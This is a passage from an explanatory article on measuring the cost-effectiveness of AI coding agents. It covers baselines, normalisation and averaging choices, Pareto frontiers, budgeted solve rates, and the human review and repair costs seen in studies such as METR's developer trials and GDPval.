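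An evaluator can also set a minimum output below which the report gives no ratio. Nine solved tasks would be a reasonable minimum under Franz's rule. The units should be tasks or whole projects, because nine passed tests from a single project are not independent successes. The evaluator should set the minimum before seeing the results and still publish the counts for baselines that fall below it, so that the report doesn't omit the worst failures.

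Even a minimum set in advance introduces some bias, because a weak baseline that reaches nine tasks by luck gets a published ratio that will tend to be too low. Similarly, Franz warns that if ratios are published only when their intervals are bounded, the published intervals may contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time.

### Choosing a strong, cheap baseline

Even with these remedies, a comparison with a useless baseline is uninformative. A better baseline is the cheapest method a sensible buyer might use instead, which is often a single model call or several independent ones.

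Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed how much such a baseline can change. They reran three elaborate agents that had reported some of the best results on HumanEval. LDB debugs failed code step by step, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. The researchers compared them with three simple strategies, each of which stops when the code passes the example tests supplied with the problem:

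- **Retry** calls the same model up to five times.
- **Warming** does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so that later answers vary more.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. None of the papers that introduced these agents had compared them with strategies like warming. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the elaborate agents might still help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. Retries work unusually well on HumanEval because its problems are short and come with tests that the agent may use.

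Du and colleagues used harder tasks and got more mixed results. They compared ten multi-agent systems with one call to GPT-4o-mini. The table shows five of these systems, with costs that appear to cover all 250 tasks at each level. It also includes a retry baseline, calculated from their separate results for three independent calls.

| Method | Easy tasks solved | Cost | Hard tasks solved | Cost |
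|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 34.47% | $0.75 | 11.09% | $0.97 |
| Three calls, at least one correct | 41.94% | $2.25 | 13.84% | $2.91 |
| Reflexion | 39.77% | $0.83 | 13.32% | $1.35 |
| Self Refine | 40.02% | $5.78 | 20.03% | $5.80 |
| ChatDev | 35.13% | $3.53 | 11.70% | $6.10 |
| MetaGPT | 29.56% | $2.20 | 9.25% | $4.95 |
| MapCoder | 24.55% | $6.05 | 5.87% | $10.55 |

On the easy tasks, three independent calls did better than all ten systems. But the three calls succeeded if any of their answers passed the benchmark's hidden tests, while each system had to submit one answer. On the hard tasks, Self Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own work, clearly beat three calls. Self Refine costs about as much as six calls, so six would be a fairer comparison. ChatDev made about 31 calls per hard task and solved hardly more tasks than the single call did.

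Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared repeated independent calls to a model with runs of a coding agent at equal cost. They used 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, with a budget of $2 per problem. Each independent call asked for a complete solution. They tested SWE-agent, which can write, execute and debug code, both in a single run and in three shorter runs that shared the budget. The independent calls solved more problems at every budget level and for all the models tested.

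Dong and Shigida also derive a measure for comparing methods under a fixed budget. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget of *B* pays for *B* ÷ *c* attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*B*/*c*). That probability is lowest for the method with the highest value of:

−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *c*

Comparing success rates at a fixed budget can favor a different option than comparing cost-of-pass, the expected cost per success. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a plain call costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time. The plain call has the lower cost-of-pass, at $1.00 against $1.11. But with $2 to spend, two independent agent attempts both fail 1% of the time, while four independent plain calls all fail 6.25% of the time, so the agent is the better choice.

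The Codeforces result has limits. The site's official judge checked the solution from every independent call, whereas an agent run produced only one solution, so the calls had many more chances to be accepted. The problems were also self-contained, and Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework. They say their findings don't diminish the value of agents in software engineering.

A single-agent baseline isn't always strong either. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 in one single-agent and six multi-agent configurations on ten benchmarks. The single agent beat five of the six multi-agent configurations across all tasks combined. But on the Python exercises in MBPP it scored 69%, while all six scored between 72% and 76%. Evaluators therefore need to check how strong a baseline is on their own kind of task.

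When a system divides work among roles, the baseline can be one agent that follows the same procedure. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had a single agent play every role in turn within one conversation. The single agent matched the versions with separate agents and cost less, because each role could reuse the history the model had already processed. This comparison shows whether separate agents add anything beyond the procedure, but it works only if all the roles use the same model.

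For work on a large existing project, a single model call is usually too weak a baseline because it can't explore the files or run the tests. When Du and colleagues evaluated models on hard tasks, the best single-call result was 22.51%, even though the models were given the relevant code. The best agent using the OpenHands harness reached 56.44%, with a different model. A minimal harness is a better baseline, since mini-SWE-agent nearly matched the best harness in Dan and colleagues' evaluation.

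Comparing against a cheap baseline can also keep a developer from adopting tools that don't help. When Jarmak tested extra tools for an agent, the version without them had both a higher score and a higher score per dollar. Comparing only versions with the tools could not have shown this.

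## How normalisation changes the ranking of systems

Even with a sensible baseline and the same measurements, different normalisations can put different agents first. To normalise results, an evaluator has to choose what to divide each one by and how to average them.

### Three winners from one set of trials

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives enough figures for readers to try this by hand. It tested three harnesses (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) on DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small machine-learning projects with 365 requirements in total. All three ran on GPT-4o, and three human experts agreed on which requirements each harness had met. These systems are long out of date, and their results are used here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

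| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, each counted by itself | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Requirements met, prerequisites included | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Cost per task | $1.19 | $3.92 | $6.38 |
| Time per task | 775 s | 1,622 s | 362 s |

The 55 tasks have 365 requirements in total, an average of 6.64 per task. MetaGPT met 22.13% of them, or 1.47 per task. If a requirement counts only when its prerequisites also work, MetaGPT met 6.55%, or 0.435 per task. The next table has the same figures for the other two systems, followed by the results divided by cost and by time in hours.

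| Requirements met | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per dollar, each counted by itself | 1.47 ÷ 1.19 = 1.23 | 2.97 ÷ 3.92 = 0.76 | 2.85 ÷ 6.38 = 0.45 |
| Per dollar, prerequisites included | 0.435 ÷ 1.19 = 0.37 | 1.92 ÷ 3.92 = 0.49 | 1.90 ÷ 6.38 = 0.30 |
| Per hour, prerequisites included | 0.435 ÷ 0.215 = 2.0 | 1.922 ÷ 0.451 = 4.3 | 1.903 ÷ 0.1007 = 18.9 |

A different system ranks first in each row. MetaGPT leads the first row because it is cheap, but falls behind in the second because 70% of the requirements it met depended on something that didn't work. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands lose only about a third of their output for that reason, which leaves them almost equal on output. Their ranking therefore depends on whether output is measured against cost or time. GPT-Pilot is 1.6 times as productive per dollar, while OpenHands is 4.4 times as productive per hour.

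The times may be misleading because Zhuge and colleagues stopped every trial at 1,800 seconds. GPT-Pilot finished by itself on only three of the 55 tasks (5.45%), so its time of 1,622 seconds mostly reflects the limit. With more time, it might have met more requirements at a higher cost.

OpenHands finished by itself on 54.54% of the tasks. Because its trials averaged 362 seconds, at most a fifth of them can have run for the full 1,800 seconds, so at least a quarter ended in some other way, perhaps by crashing. Some of its speed may come from trials that stopped before the agent had finished.

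### Tokens, dollars and changing prices

Ranking systems by tokens can give a very different order from ranking them by dollars, because token counts leave out differences in price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares systems by whether they are on the Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one. It used few tokens for the accuracy it reached, but its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's and its output tokens 7.5 times as much.

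In a newer study, *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), measuring by cost instead of tokens also changed how systems compared, helping some and hurting others. The study tested 12 combinations of model and harness on ten board games. Kimi-K2.7-Code in OpenCode was on the token frontier in six games and on the cost frontier in none, while GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex was on the token frontier in three games and on the cost frontier in all ten. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, which may explain part of the difference.

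Price per token is no better a guide to cost, as the price reversals described earlier showed. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found another reversal among the ten best agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The cheapest of the four they could price had a median cost of $0.44 per trial and used the model with the highest price per token.

Ranking systems by time changes the order again. In *SWE-Together* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 used the most output tokens, 74,000 per task, but took 23 minutes, while GLM-5.1 took 39. The location of GLM-5.1's servers may have slowed it down.

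#### Repricing old results

Price changes after an evaluation can reorder its results without a new trial, as the DevAI costs illustrate. Prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens reproduce all three published costs to within a cent, so those costs evidently include no discount for cached input. Per task, GPT-Pilot used about 607,000 input tokens and 59,700 output tokens, while OpenHands used about 1,252,000 input tokens and 8,500 output tokens.

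OpenHands used about 646,000 more input tokens and 51,000 fewer output tokens than the other system, so it is cheaper only if an output token costs more than 12.6 times as much as an input token. In 2024, an output token cost three times as much.

A cache discount would be enough to pass that point. If 90% of every system's input had come from the cache at a tenth of the full price, input would cost an average of $0.95 per million tokens, and output would cost 15.8 times as much.

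| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task, as published | $1.19 | $3.92 | $6.38 |
| Cost per task, with the assumed discount | $0.57 | $1.47 | $1.32 |
| Requirements per dollar, as published | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Requirements per dollar, with the assumed discount | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.45 |

OpenHands moves from last to first when prerequisites are included. The published figures don't show how much of the input was repeated, and a system that makes many calls on a growing history would probably gain more from the discount on repeated input.

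OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, which multiplied the model's output per dollar by five. If no other prices changed, o3 would overtake every rival that had been ahead on this measure by less than a factor of five.

Repricing does not change the order of two agents that use the same model if one uses fewer tokens of every kind, because that agent is cheaper at any prices. The order also stays the same when all prices change in the same proportion, or when the cost gap between two systems is larger than the change in relative price.

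*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) relies on the first of these cases. It counts an output token as four uncached input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one, and finds that Claude Code used the most weighted tokens, followed by OpenHands and OpenCode. According to the paper, this order doesn't depend on the exact weights. With a DeepSeek model, Claude Code used 1.69 million weighted tokens per task and OpenCode used 0.35 million. The order is certain to hold at all prices only if Claude Code used more of all three kinds of token.

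*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two systems, Vesper and OpenEvolve, first with equal token budgets and then with equal spending. Vesper ranked higher in the first comparison, but its tokens cost about 3.7 times as much. The second comparison raised OpenEvolve's budget to 146 million tokens, so that each system had about $392 to spend, and Vesper still ranked higher.

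Repricing can also uncover accounting errors. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's token logs to recalculate the cost of every usable run from one price list. For one run on SWE-bench Verified Mini, the published cost was $489.29 and the recalculated cost was $41.76, because the two calculations treated cached tokens differently. An 11.7-fold error matters more than most of the differences between agents that a cost column is meant to show.

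### Averaging over unequal tasks

Even with the unit and the prices settled, a few expensive tasks can dominate an average. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues ran 39 models on ten games for Google DeepMind and Kaggle (*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026). Poker made up 20.4% of the matches but 72.5% of the spending, because each match lasted 100 hands. A ranking by total spending would mostly show which models are cheap at poker. A coding benchmark with a few day-long tasks among many short ones has the same problem.

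The result also depends on whether the ratio is calculated before or after the tasks are combined. Suppose an agent solves one task for 10 cents and another for $10. Dividing total output by total cost gives about 0.2 solved tasks per dollar. Calculating the ratio for each task and then averaging gives (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05. Both are "solved tasks per dollar", but the second figure depends almost entirely on the cheap task. Xu and colleagues used the second method to calculate the productivity ratio for their Snake teams.

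#### Arithmetic and geometric means

To give every task equal weight, an evaluator can divide each system's cost on a task by a reference cost for that task. The average of these relative costs then depends on the reference. Here are two invented agents on two tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of task 1 | $1 | $4 |
| Cost of task 2 | $9 | $3 |
| Arithmetic mean of costs relative to A | 1.00 | (4 + 0.33) ÷ 2 = 2.17 |
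| Arithmetic mean of costs relative to B | (0.25 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of the costs | √(1 × 9) = $3.00 | √(4 × 3) = $3.46 |
| Total cost | $10 | $7 |

The choice of reference determines which system looks cheaper. B looks more than twice as expensive as A when A is the reference, but A looks 63% more expensive than B when B is the reference.

The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values, removes this problem. A's geometric mean is 0.87 times B's whichever agent serves as the reference, because the reference costs appear in both products and cancel out. Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean in 1986 for relative benchmark results of computer speed.

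The geometric mean puts A first, but a buyer with equal numbers of both tasks would pay $10 for each pair with A and $7 with B. The geometric mean treats halving the cost of a $1 task as equal to halving the cost of a $9 task, although the first saves 50 cents and the second $4.50. It is a good summary of how two systems typically compare, but it forecasts a bill poorly. The right forecast is the arithmetic mean weighted by the buyer's own mix of tasks.

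#### The Relative Cost Index

Plomecka and colleagues use the geometric mean in their Relative Cost Index. For each game they divide a model's cost per turn by the average cost per turn of all the models, and then they take the geometric mean over the games:

index of model *m* = exp( average over games *g* of ln( *C*(*m*,*g*) ÷ *C̄*(*g*) ) )

*C*(*m*,*g*) is the model's cost per turn in game *g*, and *C̄*(*g*) is the average for that game. A model with an index of 2 typically costs twice the average. The displayed figure is the index multiplied by 7.94 cents, the average cost of a turn.

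The index can tie two models that a buyer would not consider equal. GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.20 both score 2.76 cents, but the arithmetic mean of their ten per-game costs is 3.27 cents for Terra and 2.63 for Grok, which makes Terra 24% more expensive. Most of that gap comes from one board game, Lines of Action, where Terra cost 11 cents a turn and Grok 4.8. Terra was cheaper in six of the ten games, and the index's geometric mean gives those small savings the same weight as the large extra cost in Lines of Action.

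Plomecka and colleagues warn that the index depends on which models are in the pool, so they keep the averages from their first release fixed. For two models that have played the same games, the averages cancel and the order can't change. But the newest models, including all six on the paper's frontier of playing strength and cost, have no poker results, so their order relative to models with results in all ten games depends on the averages chosen.

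The choice of average affects output scores as well as costs. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, Dong and colleagues found that 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the total when they averaged scores on an ordinary scale, but 11% when they used logarithms. They also give a mathematical reason for using logarithms. The logarithm is the only continuous function that makes credit depend only on the ratio of improvement and gives two successive improvements the sum of their separate credits.

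The logarithm of zero is undefined, and one failed task makes the geometric mean of the outputs zero. Adding a small constant to avoid this brings back the arbitrary ratios that arise with weak baselines. The geometric mean therefore suits costs, which are always positive, better than counts of solved tasks.

### The frontier in place of a ratio

A Pareto frontier compares systems without combining cost and output into one ratio. It excludes any system that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. On DevAI, with prerequisites included, OpenHands is off the frontier because GPT-Pilot cost less and met slightly more requirements. MetaGPT is on the frontier because it cost the least.

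The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* draws the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by joining systems with straight lines. A point on a line between two agents represents splitting tasks between them at random, such as 30% to one and 70% to the other. The leaderboard also includes the origin, since a buyer can always use no agent, pay nothing and get nothing.

This rule excludes MetaGPT. A buyer who gave GPT-Pilot a random 30% of the DevAI tasks and skipped the rest would spend an average of $1.19 per task, the same as with MetaGPT, but would meet 8.8% of the requirements instead of 6.55%.

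The hull is useful even to buyers who would never mix agents at random, because the best choice is always on it if every requirement met is worth the same amount. If meeting a requirement is worth less than $2.04, none of the three systems is worth its cost, and above that GPT-Pilot is the best buy. MetaGPT is not the best choice at any value. The argument fails for a buyer who can't mix because they have a fixed budget and a single task, and for one who values the tenth solution less than the first.

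In the leaderboard's 2025 results, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for the average benchmark. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven.

#### How firm a frontier is

Comparing systems on a frontier means treating every difference as real, however small. Srinivasan and Menzies tested the differences in accuracy between neighbors on the frontiers of seven benchmarks and found 27 of 35 statistically unresolved. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate run cost $170.78 and solved seven more of the 48 usable tasks than a run that cost $34.16, a difference of 14.6 percentage points. Even that difference was unresolved after correction for the number of comparisons.

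An unresolved difference isn't evidence that the two agents are equal. With 48 tasks, the test can't detect a gap below 12.5 points even in the most favorable case. The best estimate is still that the extra $137 bought seven solutions at about $20 each. On USACO, a benchmark with 307 programming problems, all four steps along the frontier were resolved.

Bootstrapping measures more directly how stable a system's position is. When Zhang and colleagues bootstrapped their matches, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex stayed on the cost frontier in 94% of samples for the game Ark Nova but in only 44% for Splendor.

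The bootstrap can't detect errors in the token counts. Vats and Golev put the harness Goose on the frontier of solve rate and token use for both of their models, and found OpenCode to be worse than two other harnesses. But Goose's token counts are probably wrong, so its place on the frontier is weak evidence that it is efficient.

Adding more measures makes a frontier less useful. If time counts along with cost and output, all three DevAI systems are on it: MetaGPT as the cheapest, GPT-Pilot for its output and OpenHands as the fastest.

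### Solve rates under a budget

Another way to avoid a ratio is to give every agent the same budget and compare what each achieves. The result is easy to read, but evaluators still have to choose the budget's unit. *SWE-Duel* (2026) repeats part of its ranking with every participant limited to 638,976 output tokens, the smallest total any of them had used.

The ranking also depends on the size of the budget, since an agent that trails on a small budget may overtake the others as the budget grows. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages over all budgets up to a cap. It plots the share of tasks solved against the amount used per task and measures the area under the curve as a share of the largest possible area. The caps are 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of processor time and 30 minutes of model time.

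For a cap *B*, a task solved at a cost *c* counts as solved at every budget from *c* to *B*, so it contributes 1 − *c* ÷ *B*. If every solved task costs less than the cap, then:

score = solve rate × (1 − average cost of the solved tasks ÷ *B*)

Fan and colleagues tested five harnesses with three models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, in percent:

| Harness | Solve rate | Token score | Dollar score | Model-time score | Processor-time score |
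|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48.0 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands | 34.0 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 30.7 | 32.7 |
| SWE-agent | 28.0 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 27.7 |
| Agentless-mini | 28.0 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 27.2 | 28.0 |

Agentless leads on solve rate, tokens and dollars, but falls to third on both measures of time. It writes many candidate fixes and runs many tests on them. Its successful trials used an average of 678 seconds of processor time, while AutoCodeRover's used 5.5. The formula gives Agentless a score of 48 × (1 − 678 ÷ 1,800) = 29.9, close to the published 30.3, and gives AutoCodeRover 37.9.

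The change of leader on model time is less certain. The successful Agentless trials used an average of 151 seconds of model time, which gives a score of about 44 by the same formula, not 29.9. A score of 44 would keep Agentless in first place. Model time is also an estimate, which Fan and colleagues calculated from token counts to remove differences between providers.

Even the result for processor time depends on the cap. Agentless would overtake AutoCodeRover if the cap were above about 54 minutes, because a higher cap gives more weight to its extra solutions and less to its slowness. Fan and colleagues also switched off parallel processing, which disadvantages a harness whose many tests could run at the same time.

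Like the mean cost of successful attempts, the score excludes the cost of failures, so Fan and colleagues report that separately. With GPT-4o-mini, SWE-agent used an average of 8.9 million tokens per failed attempt and 1.9 million per successful one. The curve also assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have worked the same way until the budget ran out, which may not be true of an agent that is told its budget.

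### When a single number is justified

A buyer cannot choose a system from a frontier or a curve alone. The frontier that Plomecka and colleagues published has six models, from GPT-6 Luna at 0.13 cents a turn to Gemini 4 Carbon at 27.74 cents. Choosing among them requires a rule for trading strength against money, even if nobody writes it down.

Dividing score by cost is a poor way to rank agents. Among good agents, costs differ far more than scores, so the ratio mostly ranks them by cost. In the study with weighted tokens, score per token varied about sixfold between combinations, but token use alone varied almost fivefold. Dong and colleagues tried combining quality and cost, reached the same conclusion, and therefore recommend reporting cost separately.

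A better single number is the one from the first section, the value of the output minus the bill. With a price on waiting as well, it becomes:

net value = (value of one unit × output) − cost − (value of an hour × hours)

Readers can then see both assumed prices and substitute their own. Anyone who publishes such a number, or any ratio, should report output, cost and time beside it, along with the unit, token counts, price list and limits. They should also state the kind of average, the weight of each task, the reference system or pool, and whether the cost includes failed trials.

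A published price list also lets readers catch mistakes. *SWE-Effi* lists Llama-3.3-70B at $0.38 per million input tokens and $0.12 per million output tokens. Output usually costs more than input, so this may be an error.

If each DevAI requirement met along with its prerequisites is worth $10, and waiting costs nothing, the net value per task is $15.30 for GPT-Pilot, $12.65 for OpenHands and $3.16 for MetaGPT. OpenHands finishes 21 minutes sooner than GPT-Pilot, so it becomes the better choice once an hour of waiting costs more than $7.56. If a requirement is worth $5 instead, the threshold only falls to $7.29, because the two systems meet almost the same number of requirements.

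## Counting the work of the people who use the agent

The bills so far cover what an agent spends, but not the work of the developer who uses it. Somebody has to describe the task (specification), answer the agent's questions and approve its commands (supervision), check the result (review), and fix or redo the work if it is wrong (repair). Benchmarks avoid most of this work because the task descriptions already exist and hidden tests check the results. For a team fixing real bugs, this work can cost far more than the tokens.

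### A bill with review and repair

Suppose a developer gives a task to an agent once, checks the result, and does the task personally if the agent has failed. The expected cost of a finished task is:

expected cost = agent's cost + review cost + (probability of failure × cost of a person doing the task)

Cost-of-pass assumes that the buyer retries until the agent succeeds. In the example below, a person instead takes over after the first failure and charges $60 per task. Agent A costs $0.50 per attempt and solves 40% of tasks, while agent B costs $1.20 per attempt and solves 80%.

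| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per solved task | $0.50 ÷ 0.4 = $1.25 | $1.20 ÷ 0.8 = $1.50 |
| Agent and repair | $0.50 + 0.6 × $60 = $36.50 | $1.20 + 0.2 × $60 = $13.20 |
| Agent, repair and a $20 review | $56.50 | $33.20 |

Agent A costs 25 cents less per solved task, but agent B saves $23.30 per task when the cost of having a person repair the failures is included. B is cheaper whenever a repair costs more than $1.75, or about 70 seconds of a developer's time at $90 an hour.

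If both agents' results take equally long to check, review doesn't change the gap between them. It does affect whether an agent is worth using at all. Using one is cheaper than having a person do every task only if:

agent's cost + review cost < probability of success × cost of a person doing the task

Therefore, A saves money only if a review costs less than $23.50, or about 16 minutes of work at $90 an hour. For B, the limit is $46.80, or 31 minutes. Time spent on specification and supervision also belongs on the left side, because the developer spends it whether or not the agent succeeds.

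The success rate in the formula should count only solutions the reviewer would accept, and the reviewer's standard may be stricter than a benchmark's tests. If maintainers would merge only half of B's solutions, as METR found for earlier agents, B's expected cost before review rises from $13.20 to $37.20.

Review can easily cost more than these examples assume. According to a Google figure cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a developer spends about 60 minutes actively working on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it. At $90 an hour, that is $90 per change, not counting the reviewer's time.

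### From 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, shows how much human review can add to the time and cost of using a model. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the models' results with a human's without knowing which was which. On 220 of the tasks, completing a task took a person 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86.

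Counting only the model's own time and price, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals and 474 times cheaper. That works out at about 4.5 minutes and 76 cents per task. But the graders preferred its work to the human's in only 39% of cases. If the professional reviews every result and redoes the other 61%, the average time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The advantage in speed falls to 404 ÷ 360 = 1.12, and the same calculation for cost gives 1.18.

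| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Speed, model only | Speed, with review and redoing | Cost advantage, model only | Cost advantage, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

Including the human work exactly reverses the ranking of the models. GPT-4o ranks best when only the model's work is counted, but trying it first takes a professional longer than not using it at all. The model's price hardly matters in this comparison. If GPT-5 had been free, its cost advantage would still have been 1.18.

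The calculation probably understates GPT-5's usefulness. It assumes that a professional starts again after every loss, but other experts most often rated the losing results "acceptable but subpar". The 109 minutes may also be too long, because the graders were ranking two or more results at a time. On the other hand, the experts rated about 3% of the losing results as catastrophic, and the formula doesn't include the damage such mistakes would do.

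These models are old, and newer ones succeed more often. With GPT-5's speed and price but an 80% success rate, the advantage would be 2.1 times in speed and 2.3 times in cost. Even if the model always succeeded, the advantage would be only 3.6 times in speed and 4.2 times in cost, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking each result. Current models still don't always succeed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

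### The cost of one merged feature

An evaluator can also measure the total cost of a change until a project accepts it. In *Token Price Is the Wrong Number*, a post on the blog of the technology company Insight, velimattiv (2026) had a dozen models in three harnesses build the same real login feature. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.8, also reviewed every result, including its own, and sent each one back until it was good enough to merge. The total cost ranged from about $7 to $70.

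The table shows three of these trials. For the last column, we assumed that a person replaces the reviewing model and spends half an hour on each round at $90 an hour.

| Coding model and harness | Coding | Review by model | Rounds | Total | Total with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Copilot | $7.98 | $4.42 | 1 | $12.40 | $52.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot | $1.42 | $16.78 | 5 | $18.20 | $226.42 |
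| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | $27.04 | $2.89 | 1 | $29.93 | $72.04 |

Gemini wrote the code for the least money but needed the most review. If a human did the review, Gemini would cost three times as much as Opus.

The ranking deserves little weight because it comes from one feature, and because a second run with GPT-5.5 needed two rounds instead of one. On another feature, the reviewing model approved changes that passed as few as 12 of the team's 38 tests, so a merged change may still need repair.

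### METR's randomized trial

The formula requires separate estimates of review time, success rate and human time. A randomized trial can avoid these estimates by measuring how long developers take to finish real tasks with and without AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks that took about two hours each. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed the tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

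The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not raise the measured output by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. They also reported all the time they spent on a task, including on changes that reviewers asked for, so the measurement includes their time supervising the AI and checking and repairing its work.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

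The slowdown was measured among experts working in code they knew very well, with tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI was unhelpful in other settings or that later models would slow these developers down. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured speed matters more today than the slowdown itself, because many claims about productivity still rely on what people report.

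One such survey, by METR (2026), asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra jobs, such as a dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand but adds little to the project. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

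### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the trial's results.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
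| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. A few left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

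One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving such tasks out of a study can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours either way and two that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the study will find no saving.

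METR therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the gains for these developers. It believes, mainly from conversations with participants, that AI was speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. This is a reasonable reading, but there is still no good figure for how much time current agents save compared with working without AI.

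METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In this pilot, published in November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The figure compares two models on one task, so it can't replace a comparison with unaided work.

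### Time spent waiting for the agent

The eight hours in that pilot include only active human time, not time when the agent worked alone. This distinction is necessary because a developer can do something else while an agent runs. In METR's second trial, some developers had trouble saying how long a task had taken because they had worked on an unrelated task in the meantime.

Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes describing a task, the agent works for 50 minutes, and the developer reviews the result for 15. While the agent works, the developer describes a second, identical task to another agent, and later reviews that result too. The first task lasts from minute 0 to minute 75 and the second from minute 10 to minute 90.

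| Way of counting | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Average time from start to finish of each task | 77.5 |
| Whole period divided by two tasks | 45 |
| Developer's active time only | 25 |

At $90 an hour, the human cost per task is between $37.50 and $116.25, depending on what the developer did in the remaining 40 minutes. If they did other work that was just as valuable, the wait cost nothing, although switching between tasks takes some concentration. If they watched the agent or filled the time with unimportant jobs, some or all of the wait should be counted. Time sheets rarely record what the developer did while waiting.

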